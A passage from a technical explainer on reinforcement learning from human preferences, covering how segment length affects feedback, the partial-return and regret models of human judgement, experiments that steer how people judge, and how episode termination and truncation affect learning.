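If $H r_{\max}$ is 10, the factor is about 148 for one segment and 1.65 for ten. Du and colleagues also proved that in some environments no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of nearly this size.

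The factor comes from the flat ends of the probability curve. Suppose one policy earns 10 per episode and another earns 9, with the reward spread evenly over the steps. If a person rates whole episodes, both policies get a thumbs up almost every time. With shorter segments, the sums are closer to zero, where the curve is steeper. The table shows how many episodes of each policy we would need before the difference in their thumbs-up rates is twice its standard error:

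| Segments per episode | Thumbs up, better policy | Thumbs up, worse policy | Episodes of each policy | Ratings of each policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% | 99.988% | about 111,000 | about 111,000 |
| 10 | 73.1% | 71.1% | about 400 | about 4,000 |
| 100 | 52.5% | 52.2% | about 3,200 | about 321,000 |

Splitting the episode into ten segments helps greatly, but splitting it into a hundred is worse than ten because the sums are so close to zero that every rating is nearly random. Du and colleagues also proved a lower bound that includes a factor of $\sqrt{m}$, which is another reason against very short segments.

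The table covers only the problem of telling two fixed policies apart. An agent must also learn which states are worth visiting, and shorter segments make this easier. In a simulation with 100-step episodes and rewards of up to 0.5, Du and colleagues varied the number of segments from 1 to 100. The shortfall fell rapidly as the number rose, especially between 1 and 20 segments. The theoretical factor is about 3.5 at 20 segments and 72 billion at 1. The real shortfall can't grow nearly that much, since an agent in this task can lose at most 100 points per episode.

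In the second version, the agent receives the sum of the segment's rewards, with some random error. Du and colleagues proved that the best achievable shortfall then doesn't depend on the number of segments $m$, apart from logarithmic factors. They assume that the error comes from the individual steps, so a short segment's score has less error than a long one's. Adding up the scores of an episode's ten segments therefore gives the same total, with the same error, as a single score for the whole episode, and this total decides which policy is better. But a person's errors may not be smaller for shorter clips. If every score had the same error regardless of the segment's length, adding up ten scores would give a worse estimate of the total than scoring the whole episode once.

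When two clips are compared, the probability that one is preferred depends on the difference between their sums. Sums of 10 and 9 differ by only 1, which is on the steep part of the probability curve. Long segments therefore do less harm when the two clips are about equally good. If one clip is far better, nearly everyone will prefer it, and the answers will show little about how much better it is. The theorems don't establish how these effects balance.

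*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to large environments, where the original analysis is impractical because it treats every combination of state and action separately. The paper describes each combination by a list of features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of those features. The same exponential factor appears for thumbs-up-or-down feedback, and segment length again has almost no effect for summed scores.

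They also considered cutting each run at points chosen to suit what happened in it. Under their bound for thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, this had no substantial advantage, and the bound was best with equal segments. The bound contains a term for each segment that grows exponentially with the segment's length. With $r_{\max} = 1$, these terms add up to about 300 for two segments of 5 steps and to about 2,990 for segments of 8 and 2 steps. Since this is an upper bound, a different analysis might still show a benefit. The bound also does not account for the possibility that a complete manoeuvre, such as parking a car, is easier for a person to judge than a clip that stops halfway.

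### Watching a segment and guessing the rest

SP3O, the method of Assmus and colleagues that trains a policy directly on segment comparisons, makes the choice of length explicit. The program runs the current policy, cuts the trajectories into segments of $L$ steps, and pairs the segments at random. Several judges compare each pair. If 41 out of 50 prefer the first segment, the program turns this share into an estimated difference in score by running the Bradley-Terry formula backwards:

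$$D = \log\frac{0.82}{0.18} \approx 1.5$$

It needs many answers for each pair because a single answer gives a share of 0 or 1, for which the formula has no finite value.

The program then changes the policy to make the actions in the better segments more likely. It multiplies each $D$ by the importance ratios for the steps in both segments, which correct for changes in the policy since it produced them. Products of ratios become unstable over long segments, so short segments help here too. SP3O also clips each ratio, as PPO does.

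A segment's own rewards are a poor guide if a good action leads to reward only after the segment ends. Assmus and colleagues therefore assume that judges add an estimate of the reward the policy will receive after that point. This is the same idea as a truncated rollout in backgammon, with a person's guess in place of the network's estimate. If the guesses are correct, the policy gradient computed from segments points in the same direction as the one for complete runs.

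Short segments rely heavily on these guesses, while long ones leave fewer segments for the same amount of viewing. Assmus and colleagues put both effects into one bound. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, judges watch $N$ steps in total, and their guesses are wrong by at most $\nu$. With probability $1 - \delta$, the error in the estimated value of the policy is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

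The first term is the sampling error, which grows with $L$. The second is the error from the guesses, which shrinks as $L$ grows because discounting gives the guess less weight. For a discount factor of 0.9, 10,000 steps of viewing, $\delta = 0.05$ and a judge error of 5, the bound works out as follows:

| Segment length | Sampling error | Error from guesses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 5.00 | 5.19 |
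| 10 | 0.61 | 1.94 | 2.54 |
| 35 | 1.14 | 0.14 | 1.28 |
| 100 | 1.92 | 0.00 | 1.92 |

The total is lowest at about 34 steps. The best length rises to about 46 with ten times as much viewing, and falls to about 15 if the judge error is 1 instead of 5. Judges who can foresee how a run will continue can therefore work with shorter clips.

These figures show the direction of each effect better than its size. At this discount, every value lies between 0 and 10, so we can learn almost nothing about the policy when the possible error is 5.19. The bound also leaves out the errors from turning a limited number of answers into $D$, the instability of the importance ratios, and the time people need to understand a short clip.

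Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O on three simulated robots with segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps, and compared it with three methods that learn from complete trajectories. Judges watched the same number of steps for SP3O as for two of these methods, Online DPO and P3O, but the third method showed its judges fewer pairs. On each robot, SP3O outperformed all three methods at the longest horizon with at least one segment length. This comparison favors SP3O, because it was tried with three segment lengths and each rival had only one chance per robot. In a separate test on one robot, the best segment length increased with the amount of viewing, as the bound predicts.

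All the judges were simulated, in a way that favours short segments. The program used the rewards that the run collected after each segment, whereas a person watching five steps of a robot's gait would have to guess what happened next.

SP3O also uses far more answers than Online DPO and P3O for the same amount of viewing. With ten trajectories of 1,000 steps per update, Online DPO and P3O each use 45 pairs, or 90,000 steps of viewing. The same amount of viewing covers 2,250 pairs of 20-step segments. The program queried every pair 50 times, so SP3O got 112,500 answers per update and over 11 million in the 100 updates of a training run. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues trained robots with 700 human comparisons. Assmus and colleagues accept that SP3O suits only tasks in which feedback is easy to get, for instance from fixed rules or another AI system.

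They also tried splitting text into sentences instead of segments of a fixed length. They trained GPT-J, an older language model with 6 billion parameters, to write less toxic text, and a separate program scored the toxicity. SP3O compared single sentences, while the other two methods compared whole continuations. With continuations of up to 64 tokens (word fragments), SP3O did about as well as P3O, the more similar of the two. When the continuations grew to 128 and 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity faster and the other two methods reduced it more slowly. Toxicity is a favourable case for short segments, because a reader can usually recognise an abusive sentence without seeing the rest of the text.

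## Do people judge a segment by the sum of its rewards?

In the standard preference model, only a segment's partial return, the sum of its rewards, matters, and where the segment leaves the agent does not. Suppose the corridor floor isn't slippery. One robot goes from 2 to 3 to 4 and reaches the goal. Another goes from 2 to 1 to 0 and ends at the far wall. Each takes two steps with a reward of −1 per step, so both partial returns are −2, and the model predicts that people will split evenly between the two segments.

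### Segment regret

In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge a segment by the quality of its decisions. Their measure, *segment regret*, adds up how far each action falls short of the best one available:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

The stars mean that the agent acts optimally from then on. Each term is the action's advantage under the best policy with the sign reversed, so an optimal action adds 0 and any other action adds a positive amount. The preference formula keeps its shape, but the segment with less regret is now the likelier choice:

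$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1))}}$$

If nothing in the environment is random, the values of the states in the middle cancel, and only the two ends and the partial return remain:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

On the floor that never slips, the best value of a cell is minus its distance from the goal:

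| Path | Partial return | Value of start | Value of end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 4 |

Each move left adds 2 to a robot's regret, 1 for the step itself and 1 for the step that will undo it. The robot that reached the goal has a regret of 0 and the other has a regret of 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the one that reached the goal.

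Partial return can also be higher for the worse segment. Knox and colleagues compare two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall but the clip ends before it crashes, so it has lost no reward yet. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape, which loses it a little reward. The first clip has the higher partial return, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

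The two models make the same predictions for complete runs from the same start when nothing is random. The runs 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 have regrets of 0 and 2, so the regret model also predicts that 88% of people will prefer the short one. The models' predictions differ when a segment ends before the consequences of its actions appear, which is common in short clips. In chess or football, where almost all the reward comes at the end, nearly every clip from the middle of a game has a partial return of zero.

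### Good decisions and good luck

A good decision can turn out badly. If the floor slips again and the robot stays in cell 2, it loses one step whichever way it tried to go. But its regret is 0 if it tried to go right, because that was the best action, and 2 if it tried to go left.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (the initials stand for reinforcement learning from human feedback), therefore treat a third model separately. The *change in expected return* is the reward inside the segment plus the best value of its last state, minus the best value of its first:

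$$\Delta(\sigma) = R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

Without randomness, this is regret with the sign reversed, but randomness adds luck to it. Both slipping robots have a change of −1, so this model predicts an even split, while the regret model predicts 88% for the one that tried to go right. The two clips would look identical on video, so someone can judge by regret here only if they can see which action the robot chose. The simulated judges of Assmus and colleagues also included what would follow a segment, but they used the current policy's expected reward instead of the best policy's.

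A lottery ticket shows the difference more sharply. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and has one chance in a thousand of paying 500, so buying it loses 0.5 on average. The table shows how often each model predicts that people will prefer the first segment, with the corridor for comparison:

| Comparison | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 against 2, 1, 0 (no slipping) | 50% | 98% | 98% |
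| Buying a winning ticket against buying none | almost 100% | almost 100% | 38% |
| Buying a winning ticket against buying a losing one | almost 100% | almost 100% | 50% |

Many people would surely prefer the winning ticket. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the interface presents the question.

### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

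A preference model could describe people well and still be a poor basis for learning. Knox and colleagues therefore ask whether each model is *identifiable*. Suppose people follow the model exactly and compare every possible pair of segments of some length infinitely often. The model is identifiable if every reward function that fits all their answers has the same best policies as the true one, even if the reward functions themselves differ.

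The regret model passes this test. No segment can have a regret below zero, and a segment has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal. These segments therefore rank highest in people's answers. A learned reward that reproduces the answers must rank the same segments highest, and the highest-ranked segments under the learned reward are also the ones made up of optimal actions. The two rewards therefore have the same optimal actions in every state, and so the same optimal policies. The proof uses only the order of the segments, so it holds whether people answer perfectly or make errors.

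Partial return fails if people make no errors. Suppose an agent has one choice. A safe action earns 0. A risky action wins some amount $w$ half the time and loses 10 the other half. The risk is worth taking if $w$ is 11 but not if it is 9. Error-free answers rank the three possible segments as follows:

| Model | If $w = 11$ | If $w = 9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | win, safe, loss | win, safe, loss |
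| Regret | win and loss tied, then safe | safe, then win and loss tied |

People who judge by partial return give the same answers in both cases, even though the best action differs. The change in expected return has the same weakness, because it also ranks a win above safety regardless of the odds.

This can also happen without randomness. Suppose an agent can either fail immediately, for a reward of -10, or take a two-step path to the end. The path is better if each step gives a reward of -4, but failing immediately is better if each step gives -6. In both cases, people who compare single steps will prefer a step on the path over failing, since -4 and -6 are both greater than -10. Comparing two-step segments would solve this example, but a long enough path would cause the same problem for any fixed segment length.

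This doesn't contradict the result of Skalse and colleagues that comparisons of fragments determine the reward, because their result depends on fragments of different lengths and on errors that follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Knox and colleagues call relying on such errors "an undesirable crutch". If errors did follow the formula, someone comparing a win with safety would choose safety about once in 60,000 answers if $w$ is 11, and once in 8,100 if it is 9. Infinitely many answers would be enough to tell the two values apart, but no real dataset would, and people's errors don't follow the formula that closely.

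They also simulated small grids in which a risky cell gave a reward of 1,000 or −50 with equal probability and a safe cell gave 50. Even with errors in the answers, 3,000 comparisons by partial return never led to a near-optimal policy on any of ten grids. The same number of comparisons by regret led to one on all ten.

Partial return has two other limitations. Comparisons of single steps give no information about the discount factor, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change comparisons of equal-length segments, even when it changes the best policy.

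These results assume that people's answers follow a model. In a simulation without random outcomes, Knox and colleagues generated 100 grids and trained each model on answers that followed it. With 30 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal policies on 83 grids and the partial-return model on 73. With 3,000 comparisons, the counts rose to 96 and 91, so the regret model's advantage in ordinary tasks was modest.

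### The delivery game

Testing which model describes people better requires knowing their reward function, so Knox and colleagues taught participants one. The participants, recruited online, learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, and either one ended the episode. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick. A coin added $1 and a roadblock took away $1. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long, on a 10-by-10 grid.

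The researchers recruited 143 people and kept 50. They removed 58 who did badly on a test of the rules and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 usable answers. The table gives the average cross-entropy loss when each model predicts answers that the researchers held back from fitting it:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 |
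| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Flexible mixture | 0.548 |

Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return, but neither model predicted them well. Regret's loss of 0.573 is roughly what a model would get by giving each actual answer a probability of 56%, compared with 54% for partial return. Some loss is unavoidable because participants could mark a tie, and no model can get below 0.693 on a tie. Allowing for some random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, did not change any model's loss.

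The flexible mixture shows where people departed from both formulas. It scores a segment by a weighted sum of the start value, the partial return and the end value, and the data determine the weights:

| | Start value | Partial return | End value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-return model | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret model | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights that fit people best | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave where a segment ended nearly as much weight as the rewards inside it, but they only half corrected for where it started. A van that started close to the destination therefore still had an unfair advantage. Christiano and colleagues had tried to prevent this bias in their instructions to contractors.

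The gap between the models probably looks larger than it would in general, because Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. Such pairs help decide between the models, but an ordinary sample would contain more pairs on which they agree. In a separate test that doesn't depend on the overall loss, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment with the greater improvement in state value, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

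The researchers then used each model to learn a reward function from the answers and computed the best policy for that function. They scored policies on a scale where 0 is random movement, 1 is optimal and anything above 0.9 is near-optimal. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies. With 18 to 91 answers, the regret model did so more often. They also tested the learned rewards on 100 other maps, where the regret model did as well or better, depending on the amount of data.

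The most dramatic result is weaker evidence of how people judge. When the researchers used only their first 1,437 answers, the regret model scored 0.999 and partial return scored −12.7, which is far worse than random movement. That low score reflects the problem with equal-length segments that led them to add pairs with different endings. When they removed only those pairs from the full dataset, partial return again scored −12.7.

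### If people don't know the best policy

Regret compares each action with the best one, so the model assumes that people can recognise good decisions. But someone who has never flown a helicopter may not know which manoeuvre is right.

Knox and colleagues reply that learning from demonstrations often makes a similar assumption, that demonstrators are optimal or nearly so. They also designed the delivery game to test their own assumption under unfavorable conditions. Bad moves in the game are easy to spot, but it is hard to work out the best route from most cells. The regret model still predicted people's answers better than partial return did.

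People therefore needn't be perfect judges, but their mistakes can still mislead the program. Suppose someone wrongly believes that a door in cell 0 leads straight to the goal. They will prefer the path 2, 1, 0, and a program that assumes regret will conclude that going left is correct. Assuming partial return wouldn't help, because the program would then conclude that the cells on the left have higher rewards. Once people look beyond the end of a clip, their beliefs about the environment affect their answers whichever formula the program uses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to a related model, proposed by Marklund and Van Roy in 2024, that doesn't assume that people know how the environment works or that they use the best policy's values.

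The regret model also needs much more computation, because calculating regret under a candidate reward requires the best policy for that reward, and the candidate changes at every training step. To reduce this work, Knox and colleagues assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features and computed the expected feature totals of many policies in advance. For any new weights, the program can then multiply the weights by each stored policy's totals to get its value, and use the highest value as its estimate of the best policy's value. On the delivery map, 70 stored policies were enough, even though the researchers had removed any that were optimal for the true reward. It is less clear how to choose the policies and features for a robot with dozens of joints.

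### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why methods that assume partial return have worked so well, even if people judge by regret. Both preference models add up a number for each step of a segment and put the difference between the two segments' sums into the same formula. A program that fits these numbers to people's answers therefore learns rewards if people judge by partial return, but optimal advantages if they judge by regret. In the second case, its users treat the advantages as rewards.

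On the floor that never slips, the optimal advantage is 0 for a move right and −2 for a move left. These values are the same as the rewards in the earlier example, which added a potential to the corridor. People who judge by regret will prefer a move right to a move left 88% of the time, even though the true reward is −1 for each. A program that assumes people judge by the sum of rewards will then learn the rewards with the potential added instead of the true ones.

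This mistake does no harm if the advantages are exact. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, so an agent that treats advantages as rewards can earn at most 0 from any state, and only by always taking an optimal action. The best policies are therefore the same as before, whatever the discount factor. Learning may even be easier, because each reward immediately shows whether the action was right. This could partly explain why human answers worked better than the true reward on Enduro.

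But training a policy on these numbers is then unnecessary, because an agent that knows the optimal advantages can take the action with the highest advantage in each state.

Learned advantages contain errors, which can change how an agent behaves if it treats them as rewards. Suppose every advantage in the corridor comes out 1.5 too high, so that a move right scores 1.5 and a move left −0.5. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action in each cell still goes right and reaches the goal. An agent that treats the scores as rewards earns 1 each time it goes from cell 2 to cell 3 and back, so without a discount it does best by going back and forth forever. The two agents can behave differently only if the highest score in some state isn't 0, and the harm depends on how much reward the agent can collect in a loop. Knox and colleagues conclude that using advantages as rewards is not particularly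 harmful if this pitfall is dealt with, but that acting on the advantages directly is simpler and better.

### Learning the policy without a reward

In 2023, Hejna and colleagues used the regret model to derive *contrastive preference learning*, which learns a policy directly from the comparisons. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, this avoids modeling the optimal values again every time the reward estimate changes.

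It works because an advantage can be written in terms of a policy. Suppose the agent's objective includes a bonus for keeping its actions random, with strength $\alpha$. The best policy then chooses good actions more often than bad ones, and the probabilities give the advantages:

$$A^*(s, a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

Substituting this into the regret formula removes the reward and the values, and leaves only the policy:

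$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\alpha\left[\sum_{\sigma^1} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \sum_{\sigma^2} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]\right)}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a corridor robot that goes right with probability 0.8 has a 0.64 probability of making both moves in 2, 3, 4 and a 0.04 probability of making both moves in 2, 1, 0. The formula predicts that people will prefer the first path with probability 0.64/0.68, or 94%. If nearly everyone prefers it, training raises the probability of going right until the prediction matches people's choices. The program needs neither a reward model nor new rollouts, but the policy learns only from actions in recorded segments, as in PAWS.

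### Changing how people judge

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to choose according to a formula, rather than look for one that described how they already chose. Using the delivery game again, they aimed to change how people turned the rewards into a choice, not the rewards themselves. In each experiment, they steered one group towards partial return and another towards regret, and gave a third group no guidance.

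In the first experiment, with about 40 people in each group, the screen showed either each segment's score or its regret, labelled "opportunity cost". Calculating these figures requires knowing the true reward, so the experiment could only be a proof of concept. In the second, the researchers taught ten people per group to calculate one of the quantities and gave them practice with feedback. Each person then judged 50 pairs with no figures on the screen. A follow-up used the same training but then switched to a new game with different rewards, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth.

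The table shows how often people chose the segment that their group's formula ranked higher, compared with people who received no guidance:

| Experiment | Formula | No guidance | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
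| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |

Without guidance, people agreed with regret more often than with partial return in all three experiments, which supports the original study's result. People who had learned one of the formulas also rated their agreement with regret higher, at 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.2 for partial return.

Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out. The regret group found it harder to focus than the partial-return group and rated themselves worse at the calculation. The training may also have had little room to improve answers, since 73% agreed with regret without training.

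These groups were small. In the training experiment, the researchers excluded 9 of 19 people from the group without guidance and 9 of 19 from the partial-return group for poor understanding or inattention, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The groups may therefore have differed in more than their training.

The easiest thing to change is the wording of the question. Each group of nine people saw one version: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return, while asking about decision-making had no significant effect.

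The last experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so regret and the change in expected return were no longer the same. The researchers tried two reworded questions, each meant to move people towards a particular formula, but neither did so significantly. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage people to judge by the change in expected return, but it moved them towards regret instead.

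Learned rewards were usually better when people's answers agreed more with a formula, but the partial-return model learned worse rewards from people taught to judge by partial return than from people given no guidance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's identifiability problems, which remain even if people follow it faithfully. They suggest that researchers could collect judgements of both outcomes and decisions. With a lottery, judgements of outcomes would show that winning is better than losing, while judgements of decisions would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

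## Why does it matter how an episode ends?

The corridor robot's episode ends when it reaches the goal. Suppose a programmer also stops every run after 100 steps, because a robot that always goes left would otherwise run forever. A robot that has reached the goal has no more rewards to come, but one stopped by this limit in cell 0 would have kept losing 1 per step, and the learner has to account for those missing steps.

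*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) defines termination as an end that depends on the state the agent has reached, usually because it has succeeded or failed at the task. Truncation means that the episode could have continued, but time ran out. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* also counts other outside causes as truncation, such as a robot leaving its permitted area.

### Rewards after the cut

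Suppose a task pays 1 per step forever and the discount factor is 0.99. At any point, the rewards still to come are worth

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = 100$$

If the program cuts a run after 100 steps, the rewards collected so far have a discounted sum of 63.4. The missing rewards are worth 100 at the cut, or 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 100 ≈ 36.6 when discounted back to the start. Adding 36.6 to 63.4 gives the correct value of 100. A learner that treats the cut as a termination counts the missing rewards as 0, so it values the start at 63.4.

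The remedy is the same as for a rollout that stops in the middle of an episode: the learner's own estimate of the last state's value, $\hat V(s')$, replaces the missing rewards. Using one estimate to calculate another in this way is called *bootstrapping*. When the learner updates its estimate after a single step, the target is

$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode terminated} \\ r + \gamma \hat V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a truncation} \end{cases}$$

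A mistake where an episode is cut off also affects the value estimates of steps far from the cut. In the task that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, all steps look the same to the agent. If the learner wrongly treats one step in 100 as a termination, 99 of every 100 targets are $1 + 0.99\hat V$ and the other is 1. The estimate settles where it equals the average target, at about 50, which is half the correct value.

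Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the correction on a simulated one-legged robot. They trained it on episodes of only 200 steps, bootstrapping at each cut, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. They also found that treating cuts as terminations can make old transitions in a replay buffer misleading, because how often a run reaches the time limit depends on the agent's behaviour, which changes as it learns. On a small grid, performance fell quickly as the buffer grew when cuts were treated as terminations, but the buffer's size made almost no difference with bootstrapping at the time limit.

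### When the time limit is part of the task

When a time limit is part of the task, reaching it counts as a termination, and the agent needs to know how much time remains. For example, a football match ends after 90 minutes, and a losing team should take more risks near the end. If the agent doesn't know the remaining time, two situations that call for different actions can look identical to it.

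Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1. After jumping, it loses 1 on every further step. The best plan is to jump on the last step, but an agent that can't tell which step is last does best by never jumping.

In a second example, on a grid, the right behaviour depends on what the time limit means. Each move gives a reward of -1, standing still gives 0, one goal gives 50 and another gives 20. Episodes stop after three steps. An agent that observed the remaining time went to the closest goal if it could get there in time, and otherwise stood still. An agent that bootstrapped at the time limit learned to go for the goal worth 50, which is right if the limit exists only during training. The standard agent, which treated the limit as a termination but didn't observe the time, always headed for the closest goal, even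 when it couldn't arrive before the episode ended.

The choice can also make an agent reckless. Towers and colleagues describe a race over a fixed number of laps. If the race terminates at the finish line, the agent can cross it at a speed that would soon cause a crash. If the program only truncates the race there, the agent learns to drive as if the race will continue, which is slower but safer. When Pardo and colleagues gave the hopping robot the remaining time as an input, it similarly threw itself forward just before the end to gain distance.

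### How the software reports an ending

In older versions of OpenAI's Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, an environment returned a single flag, `done`, for both kinds of ending. To find out whether a time limit was the cause, programmers had to check a separate set of extra information, and many didn't. DQN is a widely taught off-policy method, but Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled the two cases correctly.

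Gym 0.26 and all versions of Gymnasium return two flags, `terminated` and `truncated`. A program resets the environment if either is true, but sets the future value to zero only if `terminated` is true. The developers considered putting this distinction inside the old flag, but rejected the idea because existing programs would have kept running with the same mistake, and nobody would have had a reason to fix them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a five-part result as the standard for many environments: an observation, a reward, the two flags and extra information.

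Two flags are not enough if the program loses the last observation. Environments that run in parallel usually reset themselves as soon as an episode ends, so the observation they return already belongs to the next episode. If the programmer stopped the corridor robot in cell 0, the learner would use the value of the robot's starting cell, −3.67, instead of the correct −6.79. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a paper on a software library, describes storing the final observation separately to prevent this error.

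### A constant that reverses the goal

All this assumes that the reward is known. When a program instead learns the reward from comparisons of equal-length segments under the partial-return model, adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change how well it fits the comparisons. But that constant can decide whether the agent should end the episode.

In the corridor, adding 2 turns the reward of −1 per step into +1 and reverses the best policy. The table gives the discounted returns from cell 2 on a floor that never slips, with a discount factor of 0.9:

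| Policy | −1 per step | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | −1.9 | 1.9 |
| Go left forever | −10 | 10 |

With a reward of +1 per step, the robot does better to avoid the goal, because reaching it ends the rewards. Adding the constant would not change which behavior is better if every episode had the same length. Suppose the robot stays at the goal for the rest of a ten-step episode and earns 0 per step there. Going straight to the goal then has an undiscounted return of −2, and never arriving has a return of −10. Adding 2 to every step's reward, including steps at the goal, raises these returns to 18 and 10, so going straight to the goal is still better.

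This explains the partial-return model's score of −12.7 in the delivery game of Knox and colleagues, where the constant corresponds to the cost of each move. If the model learns a reward for driving instead of a cost, the van has no incentive to finish its delivery. At $1 per move, driving forever costs about $1,000 even with the discount factor of 0.999 used for scoring, so this policy scores far below random movement. The researchers saw the same weakness in simulations on 100 other grids, where removing the pairs with different endings made the partial-return model worse but didn't seem to affect the regret model.

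The regret model avoids the problem because adding a constant that changes the best policy also changes which moves are mistakes. Someone judging by regret would rather move left from cell 3 than enter the goal if every step in the corridor earned +1, but would rather enter the goal if every step earned −1. We can therefore tell the two rewards apart from their answers.

### Endings that give away the task

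Sometimes an agent can learn a task without learning a useful reward. In CartPole, a standard test in which a cart balances a pole, the episode ends when the pole falls, so any positive constant reward teaches the agent to keep the pole up. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so any negative constant reward teaches the agent to reach the top. The developers of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, point out that both tasks reduce to learning the sign of the reward. A method that learned only that sign from people would still appear to work.

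Christiano and colleagues removed these clues from their 2017 experiments. In the usual versions of several robot tasks, the episode ends if the robot falls over. They replaced this rule with a penalty for leaving the permitted range of positions, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. On Atari, they still reset a game when it ended, but they hid lost lives and game endings from the agent, so all of training appeared to it as one long episode. When a program answered the comparisons, it applied a penalty where a game ended, except in Pong. Without these changes, it would have been hard to separate what the agent learned from people's answers from what it learned from the endings.

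### A bias towards staying alive

Some methods start with a preference for long or short episodes before they have learned anything. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this in *generative adversarial imitation learning*, or GAIL, which learns from demonstrations. A network called the *discriminator* estimates the probability $D$ that a step came from the demonstrator instead of the agent. The agent earns more for steps that look like the demonstrator's, and a common formula for its reward is

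$$r(s, a) = -\log\big(1 - D(s, a)\big)$$

Since $D$ is between 0 and 1, this reward can't be negative. Each extra step can only add to the return, while the end of an episode is worth 0 by default.

Their example has three states, which we can treat as cells 2, 3 and 4 of a corridor that doesn't slip. The demonstrator goes 2, 3, 4. The agent takes an unnecessary step back and goes 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. The move from 2 to 3 makes up half the steps in both runs, so the best possible discriminator gives it a $D$ of ½ and a reward of 0.69. The move into the goal makes up half of the demonstrator's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so its $D$ is ⅔ and its reward is 1.10. The step back never appears in the demonstration, so its reward is 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's detour has a return of 2.44, which is higher than the 1.78 it would get by copying the demonstration exactly.

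On tasks where the goal is to stay alive, this bias makes a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained the hopping robot with an untrained discriminator that always output ½, so every step earned a reward of 0.69 whatever the robot did. Each episode ended when the robot fell. Without any demonstrations, the robot reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed behavioural cloning.

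Changing the formula can reverse the bias. With $r = \log D$, the reward is never positive, so the agent gains by ending the episode early. A third formula, $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily tells the agent's steps from the demonstrator's. Most rewards are then negative, so the agent often learns to end the episode instead of imitating the demonstrator.

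### What the remedies cost

Knox and colleagues dealt with the unknown constant by fixing the reward at 0 once an episode is over. They treated the end of an episode as entering an *absorbing state*, which the agent can never leave, and added comparisons in which one segment reached this state earlier than the other. In the corridor, the first segment could be 2, 3, 4, and the second could be 3, 4 and then one step in the absorbing state. With a reward of −1 per step, the sums are −2 and −1, so the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the second segment. With +1, the sums are 2 and 1, and it predicts that 73% will prefer the first, so people's answers can now determine the reward's sign.

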